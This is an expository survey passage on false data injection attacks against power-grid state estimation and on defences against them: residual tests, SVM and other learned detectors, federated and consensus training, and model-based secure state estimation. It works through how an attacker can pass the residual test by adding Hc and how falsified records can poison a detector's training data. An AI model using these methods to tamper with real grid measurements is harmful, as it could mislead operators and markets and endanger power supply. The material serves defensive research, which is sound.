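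Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, a longer version of work from 2009, showed how an attacker can evade this test. The attacker picks any vector $c$ and adds $a=Hc$ to the readings. The estimate then becomes $\hat x+c$, and the new residual is

$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat x+c)=z-H\hat x .$$

The estimate is wrong by exactly $c$, but the residual hasn't changed, so readings that would have passed the test before still pass it.

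For example, a system might have three meters and one state variable. Meters 1 and 2 measure the flow on one line, and meter 3 measures the flow on a parallel line that always carries twice as much, so $H=(1,1,2)^T$. If the meters are equally precise, the estimate is $\hat x=(z_1+z_2+2z_3)/6$. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.45 gives false alarms 5% of the time.

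| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11, 9, 20 | 10 | 1, −1, 0 | 1.41 |
| Meter 3 raised by 6 | 11, 9, 26 | 12 | −1, −3, 2 | 3.74 |
| All meters raised, $c=3$ | 14, 12, 26 | 13 | 1, −1, 0 | 1.41 |

Changing meter 3 alone sets off the alarm. If the attacker also raises the readings on the other two meters by 3, the alarm stays silent and the estimate is further from the true value.

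Here the attacker needs all three meters, because every entry of $H$ is nonzero. Liu and colleagues prove that anyone who controls more than $m-n$ meters, or more than two in this example, can always mount such an attack. In a large grid, far fewer are usually enough, since each meter depends on only a few state variables. Their largest test grid had 300 buses and 1,122 meters. The proof guarantees an attack only if the attacker controls more than 800 of these meters, but in most cases the attacker could inject a chosen error into one state variable by changing only ten.

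The attacker also has to know $H$, which changes whenever the operator switches lines for maintenance. Liu and colleagues concede that this information is normally available only in control centres, that many meters are in protected substations, and that experienced staff may notice something odd. The simplified model also becomes less accurate for large grids. But the test tolerates some measurement error, so a change that differs slightly from $Hc$ may also pass.

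The effect of a false estimate depends on who uses it. Control centre staff use the estimates to plan for breakdowns, for instance by raising a generator's output. Electricity markets also use them. Sayghe and colleagues describe a study by Xie and co-workers in which false readings changed real-time prices on a 14-bus test grid and earned the attacker a profit.

### Detectors that learn from past readings

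The residual shows only whether the readings agree with one another. A trained classifier can take into account which states are common. If the flow in the three-meter example normally stays between 9 and 11, an estimate of 13 is suspicious even though the meters agree. But an attack with $c=0.5$ would usually go unnoticed.

*Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of an attack that no classifier can detect. Two meters have true readings of 3 and 5, and the attacker lowers both by 1. Two other meters have true readings of 2 and 4. The false readings are identical to these genuine ones, so no rule based on the readings can separate them. A learned detector can catch consistent attacks only if the false readings fall outside the normal range.

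Ozay and colleagues tested SVMs and several other methods on standard grids with 9, 57 and 118 buses. They simulated the readings, let the attacker alter a randomly chosen set of meters and trained the classifiers to label each reading as attacked or secure. The altered meters received random values with the same mean and variance as the readings. The changes were therefore typically about as large as the readings, which is larger than a careful attacker would make them.

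The learned detectors did better than the residual test. On the 57-bus grid, sparse logistic regression, a linear classifier that ignores most measurements, had accuracy and recall above 90% regardless of how many meters the attacker altered. The SVM was the best method on large grids, but its performance improved abruptly when the number of altered meters was near $m-n+1$, the smallest number that guarantees an attacker can pass the residual test. For the 9-bus grid, this is 10 meters, or 56% of the total.

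Ozay and colleagues relate this jump to the geometry of the attacks. The balance between the classes may also be a cause. Each sample was a single meter's reading, so when more than half of the readings are false, a classifier that labels everything as attacked is right more than half the time. This would also fit their finding that the linear SVM improved before the critical number on the two larger grids. Whatever the cause, the best results came when most of the readings were false, whereas Liu and colleagues' attacker needs to falsify ten out of 1,122.

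These experiments included stealthy attacks whenever the attacker controlled enough meters, although the survey by Sayghe and colleagues says they left them out. The survey fairly criticizes most studies for simulating both the grid and the attacks, and for generating the attacks at random. The detection rates it collected range from 85% to 99% for SVMs and from 90% to 99% for neural networks, but the studies used different grids, attacks and measures, so these ranges don't show which method is better.

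One of the SVM studies, *Detecting Stealthy False Data Injection Using Machine Learning in Smart Grid* by Esmalifalak and colleagues, distributed the training across substations. Each substation holds its own training set, including attacks that pass the residual test, and exchanges only its weights with the others. The substations use ADMM to reach a common classifier. The study extends an ordinary SVM that Esmalifalak (2013) trained on labelled readings in *Attack and Defend Mechanisms for State Estimation in Smart Grid*, which also proposed a detector that looks for deviations without needing labels. Both detectors use principal component analysis to replace many correlated measurements with a few combinations of them.

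Sayghe and colleagues report that, in tests on the 118-bus grid, the distributed classifiers converged to the centralised SVM for different numbers of substations. The lemma on the consensus problem predicts this, as long as every substation follows the procedure. The substations also have to use the same combinations of measurements. If each computed its own principal components, the first weight would multiply a different quantity at every substation, and forcing these weights to be equal would make no sense.

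A detector can be harder to fool if it compares readings with a forecast, because an attacker then has to produce readings that are plausible for that particular hour. Chu, Kosut and Sankar (2020), in *Detecting Load Redistribution Attacks via Support Vector Models*, consider attacks that make demand for electricity appear to have moved from one place to another. They predict each load from earlier loads and from loads elsewhere, using support vector regression, a version of the SVM that outputs numbers instead of labels. An SVM then uses these predictions to decide whether there is an attack. They trained on historical loads from PJM, a US grid operator, mapped onto a 30-bus test grid.

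But an attacker can also attack gradually. In a dissertation that includes this detector, Chu shows that filters which predict the next reading can catch sudden attacks but not gradual ones. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the estimate changes by more than 1 within a minute. A jump of 3 triggers the alarm, but if the attacker adds 0.1 every minute, the error reaches 3 after half an hour without triggering it, because each false estimate becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

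### When the detector's own training data are false

A detector needs examples of normal readings, and operators usually take these from their records. If an attacker was already adding $Hc$ when the meters produced these records, the residual test will not have removed the false readings, so they enter the training set labeled "normal". Changing the meter readings therefore has the same effect as flipping labels, but requires no access to the labels.

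Suppose a substation has recorded normal estimates of 9 and 11. Real attacks are scarce, so the operator simulates them by adding 4 to each record, which gives 13 and 15. An SVM with $C_l=1$ puts the boundary at 12. If an attacker was already adding 3 to each estimate during the recording, the "normal" estimates are 12 and 14, the simulated attacks are 16 and 18, and the boundary moves to 15. The attacker can then keep adding 3 undetected. If the attack stops, the true estimates of 9 and 11 also pass, so nothing alerts the operator to the mistake.

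Now suppose a substation with clean records and one with false records train a distributed SVM together. Their pooled normal estimates are 9, 11, 12 and 14, and their pooled attack estimates are 13, 15, 16 and 18. The two sets mirror each other around 13.5, so the common boundary lies there.

| Substation | Boundary when training alone | Boundary when training together |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records | 12 | 13.5 |
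| False records | 15 | 13.5 |

Cooperation helps the compromised substation, which would now detect a false estimate of 14, though not one of 12. But it harms the clean substation, which used to detect the simulated attack at 13 and now classifies it as normal, although nobody has touched its meters. Screening the messages could protect the clean substation in a larger network, but only if few substations have false records.

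A detector trained on old records becomes outdated as demand, equipment and weather change. Ozay and colleagues assumed in their experiments that such changes do not occur, and left them to future work. An operator can retrain the detector regularly to keep up, but this also lets a slow attack into the training data. After each round of retraining, the detector can treat a slightly larger error as normal.

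Sayghe and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks that flipped labels in the training data made SVMs worse at detecting false data in power systems. They note that few studies have addressed the problem, and they list detectors that can withstand such attacks among topics for future work.

### Recovering the state with a model

Model-based methods avoid the problem of false training data by not training on data at all. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the engineer knows how the system evolves. In the notation used for the grid,

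$$x(t+1)=Ax(t),\qquad z(t)=Hx(t)+a(t).$$

The attack $a(t)$ can be of any size and follow any pattern, but it affects at most $s$ sensors. Which sensors these are is unknown, but they stay the same over time. The aim is to detect the attack and also to find the true state despite it.

The system's state can be determined despite up to $s$ false sensors exactly when the system stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed. A system is observable if its readings over some period determine its state. To see why the number is $2s$, suppose two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most $s$ false sensors. Then at most $2s$ sensors are false in one explanation or the other. The remaining sensors would have to give the same readings in both states, which is impossible if they make the system observable on their own.

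Conversely, suppose that only $2s$ sensors can tell two states apart. An attacker who controls half of them can make those sensors read what they would read in the other state. Either state could then have produced the readings with $s$ sensors falsified, so no method can determine which state is the true one.

In the three-meter example, any single meter determines the state if there are no measurement errors. The system therefore stays observable without any two of the meters, and the operator can correct one false meter. If the readings are 10, 10 and 26, the first two meters indicate a state of 10 and the third a state of 13, so the third must be false. If the attacker also changes the first reading to 13, two meters indicate 13 and the operator draws the wrong conclusion, but can still tell something is wrong because the readings disagree. If the attacker changes all three readings with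 $a=Hc$, the readings agree and the operator can't detect the attack from them.

Observing the system over time can help. Suppose the state consists of the position and speed of a cart that moves at a constant speed. Two readings from one position sensor determine both, so three position sensors can tolerate one attack. If one of the three measures speed instead, removing the other two leaves the position unknown, so the system can't tolerate any attack. Fawzi and colleagues show that waiting for more than $n$ time steps does not increase the number of attacks a system can tolerate. This number is always less than half the number of sensors, and for almost all choices of $A$ and $H$ it is the largest whole number below half.

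Power grids are an exception if the operator relies on one set of readings. Liu and colleagues took 110 milliseconds on an ordinary PC to find an attack on the 300-bus grid that needed at most four meters and left the residual unchanged. Removing those four meters makes two states indistinguishable, so $2s$ must be less than 4. The operator can therefore be sure of correcting at most one false meter out of 1,122. This limit follows from combining the two results and ignores measurement errors. Readings over time would help only if the operator knew how the state changes, but the changes depend on how much electricity customers use.

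Finding the attacked sensors is also difficult. The exact method looks for the state that contradicts the fewest sensors, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every large system. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the contradictions, which is easy to compute but works under stricter conditions. For the readings 10, 10 and 26, the total is

$$|10-x|+|10-x|+|26-2x| ,$$

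which equals 6 for every $x$ from 10 to 13. The method cannot decide whether meters 1 and 2 are right or meter 3 is, although the exact method gives 10. The operator can solve the problem here by halving the third reading and its entry in $H$, so that all meters count equally. The total then has its only minimum at 10.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that a controller can stabilise a system despite attacks on its sensors only if the system's state can also be recovered despite those attacks. An engineer can therefore combine a resilient state estimator with a standard controller. They also show that a local control loop with trustworthy sensors can change the system's behaviour so that a remote operator can tolerate more attacks. Their basic model has no measurement noise. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) covers systems with noise, where an attacker can hide small changes among ordinary errors.

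### What each method needs to know

| Method | Required knowledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Residual test | $H$ and the size of normal errors | Attackers who can add $Hc$ |
| Learned detector | Representative records with correct labels | Attacks that look normal, changing conditions, false records |
| State recovery | $A$, $H$ and a limit on the number of false sensors | More false sensors than the limit, errors in the model |

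A learned detector doesn't need an exact model of the plant, which is useful for machines whose behaviour nobody can describe with equations. It also has no fixed limit on the number of false sensors, but its guarantees cover only attacks like those in its training data. State recovery works against any attack on up to $s$ sensors, including new ones. If the attacker controls one more sensor, however, the method can produce a wrong state without warning.

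These weaknesses differ enough that combining the methods makes sense. Protecting a few sensors also helps. In the three-meter example, protecting one meter rules out a consistent attack, because a change of zero at that meter forces $c$ to be zero. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) presents a model-based detector that uses knowledge of which sensors are secure. At the same rate of false alarms, this raised the probability of detection by up to 30% compared with similar detectors. In a distributed version, several control areas share the calculation through ADMM, so distributed training and distributed model-based detection can run on much the same communication network. The distributed version would also need protection against false messages.

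### Official guidance and present use

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that control physical processes. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the intended use, set up governance, and build safety and security practices into the systems.

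CISA warns that models of a process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. Both risks apply directly to a classifier in a control loop. For the motor in the first example, a sensible precaution would be a separate switch that cuts the power above a fixed vibration level, whatever the classifier's output. A poisoned classifier could then still cause needless stops or miss a fault below that level, but it could not keep the motor running above it.

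Researchers still propose SVMs as detectors. *PCA-Optimized SVM Framework for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, for example, uses one to protect large batteries connected to the grid. An SVM needs less training data and computing power than a neural network, which matters for cheap devices. There is much less evidence for distributed SVMs. Esmalifalak and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated grid, and Zhang and Zhu's experiments used artificial readings, e-mails and images. None of these studies reports using a consensus-trained SVM to protect a working plant.

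Much of the work on shared detectors has moved to federated learning. *Detection of false data injection attacks in distribution networks* (2024) uses vertical federated learning, in which the participants hold different measurements of the same events, and tests it on simulated networks with 37 and 123 nodes. This suits a power grid better than a distributed SVM does, because the SVM's consensus constraints require every node to use the same weights and therefore to measure the same kinds of things. A group of identical motors or pollution sensors would meet that requirement, but substations with different lines and equipment generally measure different things.
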